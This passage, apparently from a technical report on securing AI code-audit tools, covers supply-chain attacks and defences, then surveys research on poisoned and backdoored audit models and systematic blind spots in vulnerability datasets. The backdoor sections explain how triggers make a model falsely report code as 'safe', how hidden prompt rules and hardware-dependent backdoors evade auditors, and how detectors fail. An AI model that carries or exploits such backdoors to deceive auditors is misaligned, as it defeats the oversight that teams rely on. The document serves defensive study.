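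An attacker can publish a malicious copy of a tool under a similar name and wait for people to choose it by mistake, without breaking into anything. This method has worked in stores for other kinds of software. MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025) describes a malicious package on npm, the main store for JavaScript code, that contained the real Claude Code and three extra files to intercept its traffic. The package page could display a link to a genuine repository because npm did not check such links. The malicious package had been downloaded 435 times by the time npm removed it, compared with more than five million downloads a week for the real one.

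TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) reports a larger case, in which 77 counterfeits of legitimate tools appeared within a week on Open VSX, an open marketplace for editor extensions.

Weaknesses in a published model can also spread to models derived from it. A developer may train the model further on security data, compress it to fit a smaller computer and upload the result under a new name. Somebody else may then merge that version with another model. Withdrawing the original does not remove these derived models. To find out whether it has an affected model, a team needs a full record of how each model was derived, but often the only record is what the uploader chose to write.

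### Hosted models that change or disappear

A team using a hosted model has no file to inspect, so when the supplier changes something, the team may notice only that the findings look different. Copilot, for instance, can switch models automatically, so two audits of the same code a day apart may come from different models. Some suppliers offer dated versions that are supposed to stay the same. These are worth paying for, but the team is still relying on the supplier's word. If the team records the model's name with every audit, it can at least see when to test again. The section "How to test an audit tool" covers that testing.

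Access can also end at short notice. GitHub withdrew a Claude version in November. After security incidents, Cursor closed its marketplace, the KICS action went offline, and LiteLLM paused new releases for several days.

A team should decide in advance what happens when an audit doesn't run. If the pipeline treats a missing audit as a pass, an outage lets unreviewed code through. If it blocks every merge, people will look for a way around it, especially when a fix is urgent. A sensible compromise is to block only changes to sensitive code until a person has reviewed them.

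### Pinning and waiting

Pinning a dependency means fixing it to an exact version instead of accepting the newest. Pinning the Trivy action to a commit hash helped, but pinning it to a tag did not, because the attackers had moved the tags. A hash is a long number computed from the content, so a request for the old hash cannot return new code.

GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside every poisoned tag. Aqua suspects the attackers first moved the tags and then published immutable releases, which locked in the malicious code. Aqua recommends relying only on the full hash.

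Pinning also protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which uses fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. It recommends a lock file that records hashes as well as version numbers, because checking the version number alone won't detect a changed file.

Pins have to cover everything the tool downloads, including what it fetches while running. A pin can also break if the vendor deletes that version. Checkmarx permanently deleted the older versions of its actions after the March attack, so a pipeline pinned to an old, clean version would presumably have stopped working. A team that pins during an attack may pin the malware. Editor extensions often update themselves, so Checkmarx tells customers to turn automatic updates off.

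A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer refuse any release younger than, say, three days. How well this works depends on how long malicious releases survive:

| Malicious release | Date in 2026 | Time available | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March | 3 h 20 min | Aqua Security |
| Trivy action | 19–20 March | about 12 h | Aqua Security |
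| Checkmarx extensions, first wave | 23 March | 12 h 48 min | Checkmarx |
| LiteLLM | 24 March | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| KICS image | 22 April | 28 min | Checkmarx |
| Checkmarx extensions, second wave | 22 April | up to 8 h 14 min | Checkmarx |
| Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins | 9–10 May | about 31 h | Checkmarx |
| Claude Code extension | 29 October | about 11 h | CNA |

All of them were gone within three days, as was the Trivy extension from February. Waiting three days before installing would have stopped every new release in the table. It might not have stopped the Trivy action, because the attackers attached their code to old version numbers and copied the original dates. An installer that went by those dates would have treated the malicious code as years old. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which closes a similar gap.

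Willison calls waiting periods probably the best defence available, but notes that they rely on somebody else spotting the attack. People noticed the LiteLLM malware because it crashed machines. If everybody waited, fewer victims would raise the alarm, and discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages for PyPI. Waiting also delays security fixes, though two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt them by default.

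### Signatures, provenance and bills of materials

Checking digital signatures would have exposed the forged Trivy commits. GitHub had signed the originals when the project merged them through its website, and the attackers' versions were unsigned. But a signature only helps if the software that fetches the code checks it, and pipelines that relied on the tags alone kept running normally.

The verified badge on the Claude Code extension showed which account had published it, but not whether Anthropic had approved that particular file. If Anthropic had signed each release with its own key, and Cursor's editor had refused to install anything without that signature, access to the marketplace alone would probably not have been enough to get an unapproved file installed. Signing keys need protection too, since Aqua says the Trivy attackers tried to push code designed to steal some.

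Provenance is verifiable evidence of who built an artefact, from what, and how. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on it. Build level 1 requires a provenance record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build so that a project's own build steps can't easily forge the record.

Provenance records work well against attacks like the one on LiteLLM, in which the attackers bypassed the company's build process. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) warns of the danger of published packages that don't match their source code. A user who accepted only packages with a record from LiteLLM's own build would have rejected the malicious ones. LiteLLM had not yet adopted PyPI's system for such records in March, but has since.

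Provenance would have helped much less with Trivy 0.69.4, because the project's own automation published that release after the attackers took over a service account. Valid provenance proves only where a release came from. An accurate record could have named the right project, the right build service and the usual steps, and the program would still have stolen passwords. Users could look up the commit named in the record and check whether anyone trustworthy had reviewed it, but few teams do this for every update.

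The same limits apply to model signing, in which a supplier signs the hashes of the model's files. A valid signature rules out look-alike models and files swapped in transit, but not poisoned training data, because the supplier would sign the resulting model in good faith.

A bill of materials is a list of everything a product contains. It would have made the clean-up after these attacks faster, though it wouldn't have stopped any of them. Some people had LiteLLM on their machines only because another package had installed it, and a complete list would have shown that. For an AI audit tool, the list should also include the model, its version, the models it derives from and, as far as is known, the training data. The list needs hashes as well as names. Checkmarx lists version 2.1.20 of its KICS image among both the malicious tags of 22 April and the replacements it recommends, so that tag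 seems to have pointed to different contents at different times.

### Credentials

Attackers used stolen credentials to extend one attack on Trivy into a campaign that lasted for months. Aqua missed some of the stolen credentials when it replaced them in March, and Checkmarx was still dealing with the effects in May. A credential that expires within minutes would have been useless to an attacker who returned weeks later. PyPI's Trusted Publishers replace permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones, and both LiteLLM and Checkmarx have moved towards such credentials.

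Short-lived credentials do not help if malware uses them immediately, while the build is still running. A better first step is to give the auditor no access to publishing credentials, since a scanner only needs to read code and report findings. LiteLLM now plans to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments. That separation alone would probably have prevented its incident, even with an unpinned Trivy.

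An AI audit tool that also writes fixes is harder to confine because it needs permission to propose changes, but it does not need permission to merge or publish them. Checkmarx also recommends restricting which outside addresses a build machine can contact, which would have hindered most of the thefts in these cases. If the tool uses a hosted model, the model's address must be permitted as well.

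### Guidance and legal duties

Official guidance now covers models as well as ordinary code. Since 2024, voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST has advised AI producers to track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives. After the March attacks, Hartman reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities included an entry connected with the campaign. Such an entry normally gives federal civilian agencies a deadline to fix the problem. Private companies often follow the catalogue too, but have no general duty to do so.

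The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software sold commercially in the EU, whether or not it contains a model. As adopted in 2024, the act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident that puts malicious code into a product can count as severe. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also draw up a bill of materials covering at least the product's direct dependencies, though they don't have to publish it.

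The act leaves gaps for users of AI audit tools. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is largely exempt, and a purely hosted service may fall outside the act unless it forms part of a product. The act requires a bill of materials for software components, but does not expressly require it to list a model's training data or the earlier models it was built from. A team that wants this information, or advance notice of model changes, has to require it in the contract.

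## Poisoned and backdoored audit models

Pinning a model's version and checking its signature don't verify what the model has learned, so an attacker who can influence its training doesn't need to break into the release process.

### Poisoning, backdoors and bad labels

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of material into training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, which stays dormant until the model meets a chosen cue, the trigger. The simplest backdoor in an audit model works like this:

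- If the code contains the trigger, the model answers "safe".
- If it doesn't, the model gives the same verdict as an honestly trained one.

An attacker who knows the trigger can submit it together with a vulnerability and expect a clean report. Everybody else gets normal service.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. If an attacker gets enough examples of one kind of flaw labeled "safe" into the training data, the model will tend to miss that kind of flaw in anybody's code. This is easier to discover, since any test that includes the flaw will expose it.

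Training data also contains many accidental labelling errors, and "Systematic blind spots" covers the misses they cause. These errors rarely correlate with a cue that an outsider can reproduce at will, but a model can sometimes learn a chance association with such a cue from untampered data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) deals with these "natural backdoors" in code models. Someone who discovers one can use it much like a planted backdoor.

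### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. For an audit model they are:

attack success rate = vulnerable samples with the trigger that the model calls "safe" ÷ all vulnerable samples with the trigger

clean accuracy = samples without the trigger that the model judges correctly ÷ all samples without the trigger

The attacker wants both to be high. Neither means much without the same figures for an honest model, which also misses flaws.

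Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, show why a poisoned model should be compared with a clean one. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The training data was 1,000 correctly labelled synthetic alerts, 85% of them benign, plus 100 malicious alerts from one user that they had deliberately labelled benign. In a separate test, both models dismissed every malicious alert from that user, an attack success rate of 100%. When trained only on the correctly labelled alerts, Llama dismissed 20% of that user's malicious alerts and Qwen 71%, so poisoning raised the rate by 80 percentage points for Llama and 29 for Qwen.

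The accuracy figures raise a bigger doubt about whether the poisoned models had a backdoor at all. Both scored exactly 82.7% on the general test, and Qwen scored 17.3% before any training. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the untrained model flagged every alert and the poisoned models dismissed every alert. In that case, the poisoned models were useless rather than backdoored. Karlsen and Eilertsen report only overall accuracy here, which can't rule this out. Recall on other users' alerts would show whether the models dismissed those too.

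The scenario is still realistic. A security team replaces its model with a fine-tuned version, one trained further for a particular job, because it scored better on a benchmark. The score doesn't measure what else the model learned from the extra training.

### Why an ordinary test set says little

Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million and a team tests the model on 1,000 random inputs. The probability that the test includes the trigger at least once is

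1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the team would need about three million inputs. Even then, the backdoor changes the verdict only if the input with the trigger is also vulnerable, and the result is one more miss. Since GitHub's own estimate has Copilot leaving about a third of real issues unreported, one more would hardly stand out.

The attacker can put the trigger in the one pull request that matters instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. A test set estimates the model's average performance, so it can miss a failure that occurs only on a rare input the attacker chooses. Tests with known flaws, which "How to test an audit tool" describes, can miss it too unless somebody guesses the trigger. The attack works with an ordinary rare trigger and doesn't require the cryptography in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems.

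### Pre-training data

Large language models do most of their learning in pre-training, on huge collections of text and code from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page or a repository, so an attacker can get some material into the training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed a fixed share of that data, which would make large models hard to poison. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), which might train on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that share is 260 million tokens.

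*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their absolute number. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

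The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. A plausible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution by clean text.

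In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model further so that it would switch from English to German after the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. They also tried cues that only resembled the trigger, and these mostly failed to activate the backdoor. This precision makes a backdoor harder to find by accident.

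None of these models audited code. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Suppliers also train models much further before release, and the study did not test whether the backdoors survive that training. A wrong "safe" verdict is a simple output, but the model would have to produce it while auditing code, a task it learns mostly in later training. It is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for that. The result does remove the reassurance that a big enough training set would dilute the poison until it had no effect.

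### Fine-tuning data and adapters

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, and suppliers often get it from contractors or public collections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, given the same number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

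Code models are no more resistant to poisoning. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned the data used to train CodeBERT, a small code model, to summarise functions. They tried three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. All nine combinations reached an attack success rate of 100%, while the quality of summaries for ordinary code changed by less than 10%. Reading the training data is unlikely to help much, since people in an earlier experiment picked out only 4.45% of the poisoned examples.

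An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the whole model. Developers share adapters because they take little compute to train and are quick to download. A team that trusts the original model and adds a stranger's adapter is also trusting the stranger. Once somebody merges the two files, the result looks like any other model.

### Instructions, templates and prompts

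An attacker can also add a backdoor without changing the model's weights, by hiding it in the text the model receives along with the code. Several companies let customers build a custom assistant by writing instructions for a general model. Users normally can't see those instructions, so a dishonest author can include a rule that applies only when the code contains a trigger.

In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on detecting vulnerabilities, writing code and writing code comments. For vulnerability detection, they gave four commercial models (Mistral Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 47 samples of vulnerable Python code covering 11 kinds of flaw. The models had to name the flaw or answer "safe". The researchers had another model draft the hidden instructions and revise them based on the target model's answers, which cost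 between $0.69 and $7.95 per target for this task.

With the trigger present, the four models called vulnerable code "safe" in 92.7% of cases on average. The trigger had almost no effect under honest instructions (3.7%), so the hidden rule was responsible. On code without the trigger, the backdoored assistant was 57.6% accurate, compared with 46.3% for one given a plain honest instruction. A customer comparing the two on ordinary code would therefore have preferred the backdoored one.

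These figures come from a small test. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that 20 of the 47 samples went into developing the instructions and only 27 into the final test. The gain in accuracy then amounts to about three samples per model. The attack was also less reliable outside Python, where Chen and colleagues used 94 tasks from another collection:

| Language | Average attack success | Lowest of the four models | Highest of the four models |
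|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 92.7% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Go | 59.2% | 21.1% | 84.2% |
| JavaScript | 50.0% | 17.4% | 78.3% |
| C++ | 45.3% | 4.8% | 76.2% |
| C | 45.2% | 12.9% | 74.2% |

Claude Sonnet had the lowest rate in each of the other four languages. In Python, the backdoor in Mistral Large also sometimes took effect without its trigger. The model called about a quarter of the vulnerable samples "safe" when the trigger was absent, which an ordinary recall test might well reveal.

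Defences helped only partly. When asked to check instructions for backdoors, GPT-5.4 caught every example of an older attack that spelled out its rule, with no false alarms on clean instructions. The new instructions escaped this kind of check in 60 to 100% of attempts, depending on the task and the model. Three published defences, applied to the audit task on GPT-5.4, left attack success at 100%, 88.9% and 81.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest extracting every "if the input contains this, do that" rule from the instructions and testing the model with and without the condition, but they haven't tried it yet. This test requires access to the instructions, which the platform operator has and the user doesn't. A team that writes its own audit instructions, and reviews changes to them as it would code, avoids this particular attack.

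An attacker can also hide such a rule in a chat template. Open-weight models usually come with one, often a small program that assembles the text the model receives. An altered template could add an instruction only when the code under review contains a trigger, even if the model's weights are unaltered. Templates are human-readable and usually short. A team that downloads a model should compare its template with the one the original developer published.

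An attacker can also change a prompt on its way to the model. In *AKRASIA* (2026), Chua, Nambiar and colleagues assume that the attacker runs a service that improves customers' prompts, or has taken over the network between the customer and the model. The attacker adds worked examples to the prompt that teach the model a backdoor for the length of one conversation. The researchers tested six recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on writing code, choosing the right completion and predicting a program's output. The highest average success rate was 99.34%, and the attack held up in 14 of 18 tests against existing defences. The study didn't include auditing, but an audit tool that sends its prompts through an outside service would be exposed in the same way. Sending prompts directly to the model's supplier over an encrypted connection removes most of the opportunity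 for this attack.

### The record so far

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) planted backdoors in code models by poisoning their training data. It found that triggers whose wording varied worked almost as well as fixed ones, so a defender can't count on finding one suspicious string repeated throughout the data. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) describes a later poisoning attack with success rates of up to 100% on several tasks, including defect detection, which is close to auditing.

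Much of the research since then has concerned models that write code. CodeBreaker, published in 2024, taught such models to suggest vulnerable code that conventional scanners and GPT-4 tended to miss. Newer models catch most of this code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) rebuilt samples of this kind and tested newer models on them. GPT-4 found the flaw in 12% of the samples designed to get past it, and GPT-5 mini found it in 94.67%. All of the samples were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure how often GPT-5 mini wrongly flags safe code.

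Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in a deployed audit model. This is only limited reassurance, because investigators who traced a break-in to a vulnerability the model hadn't reported would probably treat it as an ordinary miss.

### Scanning a model for its hidden target

Yan and colleagues also built a scanner, CodeScan, for models that write code. It looks for the vulnerable code that the attacker wants the model to suggest, and it doesn't need the trigger. This works because a poisoned model that has started to write the attacker's code will usually finish it, even when the trigger is absent. The scan has four steps:

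1. The defender names a kind of flaw and supplies 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each program and lets the model continue. It repeats this with every token in a large vocabulary.
3. It compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring details such as variable names. Honest continuations usually differ from program to program, so a structure that keeps coming back is suspicious.
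4. GPT-5 mini checks whether the recurring structure contains the flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

The last step is necessary because honest models repeat themselves too, for example when they list the months of the year. BAIT, an older scanner for general language models, looks for continuations that repeat word for word and lacks that step. The researchers compared CodeScan with BAIT, with BAIT plus a vulnerability check, and with a method that skips the structural comparison and gives every set of continuations to GPT-5 mini. The counts below follow from their published rates for models of about 7 billion parameters:

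| Method | Poisoned models in which it found the right hidden code | Clean models it wrongly reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with vulnerability check | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini on everything | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 1 hour |

CodeScan also raised an alarm on the other three poisoned models but recovered the wrong code. These are very good results, and the scanner only needs to send prompts and read answers. However, the false-alarm rate of 7.4% is based on only 27 clean models. At that rate, if one model in 100 were poisoned, a scan of 100 models would produce one correct alarm and about seven false ones.

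The defender also has to guess the kind of flaw in advance. CodeScan's main tests covered three kinds, and a further check covered two more. A model poisoned to produce some other kind of flaw would pass.

This approach is hard to apply to audit models. The hidden target in a code-writing model is a distinctive piece of vulnerable code that an uncompromised model should rarely produce, whereas in an audit model it is the word "safe", which an uncompromised model produces routinely. A scanner for audit models would have to search for the trigger instead, meaning an addition to the code that turns many different correct warnings into clean reports. That search is much larger because the addition could be almost anything.

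### Statistical traces in training data

Someone who has the training data can look for the poison directly. The best-known method, spectral signatures, relies on the fact that poisoned examples have the trigger in common. A model trained on the data represents each example internally as a long list of numbers, and the shared trigger tends to push the poisoned examples in the same direction. The defender takes all examples with the same label, finds the direction v in which their representations vary most, and gives each example x a score:

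score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

R(x) is the representation of example x, and R̄ is the average representation for that label. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

Le and colleagues found that most researchers had copied the settings for this method from work on images. They tried 28 combinations of settings against each of nine attacks on code summarisation, and the usual settings were not the best against six of them. In one case, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after a clean-up with the usual settings, but 4.29% of the time with better ones. No combination was best against every attack, because the right settings depend partly on how much of the data the attacker has poisoned, which the defender doesn't know.

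Le and colleagues deleted a fixed 10 or 15% of the data. If only 1% is poisoned, at least nine out of ten deleted examples are clean, however good the scores are. They also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicts whether the attack still works. This fits Souly and colleagues' result, because if a few hundred poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, the attack may still work after 90% of several thousand are removed.

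An audit tool's customers can't use spectral signatures, because they don't have the training data. They can ask the supplier whether it runs such a check, what settings it uses, and how it tested those settings.

Detectors that inspect the finished model can be just as sensitive to the attacker's choices. Jun Yan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) that detectors with high scores on standard benchmarks did much worse when the backdoor was trained more intensively or more gently than in the benchmark. A detection rate therefore measures performance only on the attacks tested, and an attacker who has read the same research could choose different training settings.

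### Repairing a model

Further training on clean data is the obvious repair, but it has also proved unreliable in experiments. When Souly and colleagues tried it on their language-switching backdoor, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. According to research summarised in *Securing Code Understanding*, poisoned code models may also keep a backdoor after fine-tuning for a new task. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived the kind of safety training that suppliers use.

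A more targeted repair reconstructs the trigger, or something close to it, and then trains the model to answer correctly when the trigger is present. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) is about removing backdoors from code models, including defect detectors that pass faulty code when they see a trigger. This kind of repair requires access to the weights. It also depends on finding the right trigger, so a second backdoor with a different trigger could survive.

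If the team knows that a model is poisoned, going back to a version from before the poisoning is usually safer than repairing it. If the poisoning happened during pre-training, there may be no such version, and the realistic choice is to use a different model.

### A backdoor that depends on the hardware

All the backdoors above are triggered by a cue in the text. In *FLOATDOOR*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built one triggered by the machine the model runs on. It exploits the same rounding differences that make training hard to reproduce. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same model produces very slightly different results on each. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

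Loose and colleagues used one adapter to amplify these differences until the model could tell the platforms apart, and a second to tie insecure behaviour to one of them. They tested the result on Qwen3-8B, which had to write code for a set of deliberately difficult Python tasks, and had CodeQL judge the code:

| Version of the model | Share of insecure code |
|---|---|
| Without the insecure behaviour | 11.8% |
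| Backdoored, on the auditor's processor (Nvidia H100) | 15.7% |
| Backdoored, on the target processor (Nvidia A100) | 49.0% |

Insecure code rose by an estimated 37.3 percentage points on the target machine and 3.9 points on the auditor's. The margins of error are fairly wide, at about 5.5 and 3.3 points respectively, but the difference between the machines is clear. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points. An auditor who tested the model on the H100 would have found little wrong with it.

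The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to alter the model before the victim downloads it, know which hardware the victim will use, and have access to the same hardware. Loose and colleagues tested it on code generation, and nobody has shown it for an audit model. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the task, so an attack that makes an auditor answer "safe" on one kind of processor seems possible.

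Loose and colleagues tested simple defences on a harmless version of the backdoor that only marked which platform it was on. Running the model with more precise arithmetic, or deleting the smallest 10% of its weights, reduced the platform signal from 100% to below 1% with hardly any loss of general ability. They did not test these defences against an attacker who prepares for them, and the more precise arithmetic makes the model noticeably slower.

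The easiest precaution is to test the audit model with the same hardware, software and settings that it will use in production. About half of the programs generated on the A100 were insecure, so even a small test would have revealed the problem. A team that hosts its own model can do this. With a hosted tool, the supplier chooses the processors and can change them without telling anyone, so the customer would have to repeat the tests regularly through the same service that handles its real code.

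## Systematic blind spots

A blind spot is a class of vulnerabilities that an audit model misses repeatedly and predictably, without anyone having planned it. Every model misses some vulnerabilities, even without a backdoor, and a team that relies on clean reports needs to know whether those misses are random or concentrated in certain kinds of flaw.

### Telling a blind spot from other misses

Repeating an audit tends to catch random misses but not systematic ones. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of the vulnerabilities in a single-pass test. That result doesn't show which kind of miss it makes. If it has an independent 60% chance of finding each vulnerability on every pass, three passes would find about 94% of them (1 − 0.4³). If it always finds the same 60%, three passes would still find only 60%.

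The team should repeat the audit and also test the tool on other examples of the same flaw, because a tool set to always give its most likely answer will repeat even an unlucky miss. If the model misses the same flaw in twenty other functions, it has a blind spot rather than an isolated problem with one function.

Blind spots differ from limits of scope because no tool can list its own blind spots. A tool can list the files it skipped, as Copilot does, and users can fix the omission with a longer time limit or a changed setting.

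A blind spot differs from a backdoor in being unintentional. It doesn't depend on a trigger, but an attacker can also cause misses that need no trigger by poisoning labels, so a team may never learn that somebody planned what looks like a blind spot.

Some missed flaws could be classed as either a limit of scope or a blind spot. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, discuss a function from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that divides by one of its arguments. If another part of the program calls the function with a zero, the program crashes, and this was a real vulnerability. Suppose an audit tool shows its model the function without the code that calls it, and the model answers "safe". It makes most sense to call this a blind spot of the tool, because the tool lists the function's file as reviewed and will miss every other flaw of this kind, but not of the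 model, which never saw the code needed to answer correctly. The team can check by adding the calling code and auditing again. If the model still misses the flaw, the model has a blind spot too.

### How training produces blind spots

Most research on trained classifiers relies on datasets built from security fixes. The builders find commits that fix a vulnerability and label the old version of every function those commits changed as "vulnerable". This takes little effort, but the labels are often wrong. For example, if a fix adds a parameter to a function, the programmer also has to change every function that calls it, and those functions are labelled vulnerable too.

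For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, two researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. The labels were right for 65 of the functions from DiverseVul, 47 from Devign and 39 from BigVul.

Experts have reached different results when checking the labels in the Devign dataset. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, accepted 68 of the 100 labels they checked. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 of the dataset's vulnerable functions and accepted 24% of the labels. The samples were small, but the gap suggests that specialists don't agree on which function a flaw belongs to. A model trained on such labels is unlikely to learn the distinction more precisely than the people who made it.

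Training labels cause a blind spot when they are wrong in the same way for a whole class of flaws, whereas random errors make a model less accurate in general. Flaws spread over several functions are a likely example, since a dataset that labels each function separately cannot record them correctly.

Blind spots are harder to notice when code in the test set also appears in the training set. Ding and colleagues found that up to 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in a test set were exact copies of functions in the training set, so a model could classify them correctly from memory. Many datasets also split old and new code at random between the two sets. A model may then be trained on the fixed version of a function and tested on the older, vulnerable one, which can't happen when a team audits newly written code.

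The data is also narrow. Devign consists of C code from two projects, the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals, and 53 of them used Devign, BigVul or a third dataset, ReVeal. In their own sample, the flaws were often memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Training on this data gives a classifier many examples of buffer handling but probably very few of web pages that don't check who owns an account. Large language models learn from a much wider range of code, but their suppliers rarely publish what it contains, so outsiders usually can't tell which kinds of flaw it leaves out.

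A model can also learn cues that occur alongside vulnerabilities without causing them. Risse and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple classifier that was given only the number of times each word appeared in a function. It had no information about the order of the code, which matters because a check that comes after the dangerous operation is useless. It scored about as well as the best published models, so high scores on these datasets are weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise vulnerabilities.

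Risse and Böhme approached the same problem by editing code in ways that don't change what it does. They tested six models, and reordering a function's parameters turned between 2.3 and 10.6% of all verdicts from right to wrong, depending on the model. Training on edited code seemed to help at first. On Devign, it restored 69% of the lost accuracy when the test used the same kind of edit. When the test used a different kind, the loss was 30% larger than with no such training at all. The models had learned to cope with particular edits. (Descriptions and comments can shift verdicts too, which is the subject of "How the material under review can mislead the auditor".)

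The last cause is missing context. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable and found that none could be recognized as vulnerable from its own code alone. In most cases, one also needed to know what another function does or what values the callers pass in. Nevertheless, 88% of the papers in their survey defined the task as judging a function by itself. Suppliers can do more about this cause than about the others because an agent can open other files, but it still has to work out which ones matter.

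### Vulnerable–patched pairs

A vulnerable–patched pair is the same code before and after a security fix. A model gets the pair right only if it flags the old version and clears the new one. The two versions usually look almost the same, so a model that relies on general impressions will give both the same verdict.

Risse and Böhme tested six models that ranked among the best on a public leaderboard or were closely related to models that did. The models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the standard Devign test, but 43.4% on pairs of vulnerable and patched code made from the same data, where a coin flip would score 50%. A score below 50% on these balanced pairs means the models flagged the patched versions more often than the vulnerable ones.

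Ding and colleagues then built a better dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 non-vulnerable functions in C and C++. They labelled a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that models were trained on older code and tested on newer code. In their own check, 86 to 92% of the labels were right.

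The models did far worse on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues measured them by F1, a common score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul, and 18.05% after training on PrimeVul. Its accuracy on PrimeVul was still about 97% because only 2.7% of the test functions were vulnerable, and labeling every function safe would have been slightly more accurate.

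Ding and colleagues also scored pairs:

| Verdicts on a pair | StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | GPT-4, asked to reason step by step | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2.30% | 12.94% | 22.70% |
| Both flagged as vulnerable | 8.16% | 54.26% | 26.24% |
| Both passed as safe | 88.30% | 24.47% | 26.42% |
| Both wrong | 1.24% | 8.33% | 24.65% |

StarCoder2 labeled nearly all the code safe, while GPT-4 labeled most of it vulnerable. The two would seem very different in everyday use, but neither could distinguish most of the vulnerable code from its fixed version.

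These scores are out of date, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) collects later results on pairs, which are better but still not good. Among models without special training for the task, the best result on any published set of pairs is about 22%, from DeepSeek-V3.1. That test was harder than PrimeVul's because it also required a correct explanation. The paper also shows that F1 can be badly misleading. In one study it covers, calling everything vulnerable earned the highest F1, even though that strategy gets no pair right. On a balanced set, the strategy has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%.

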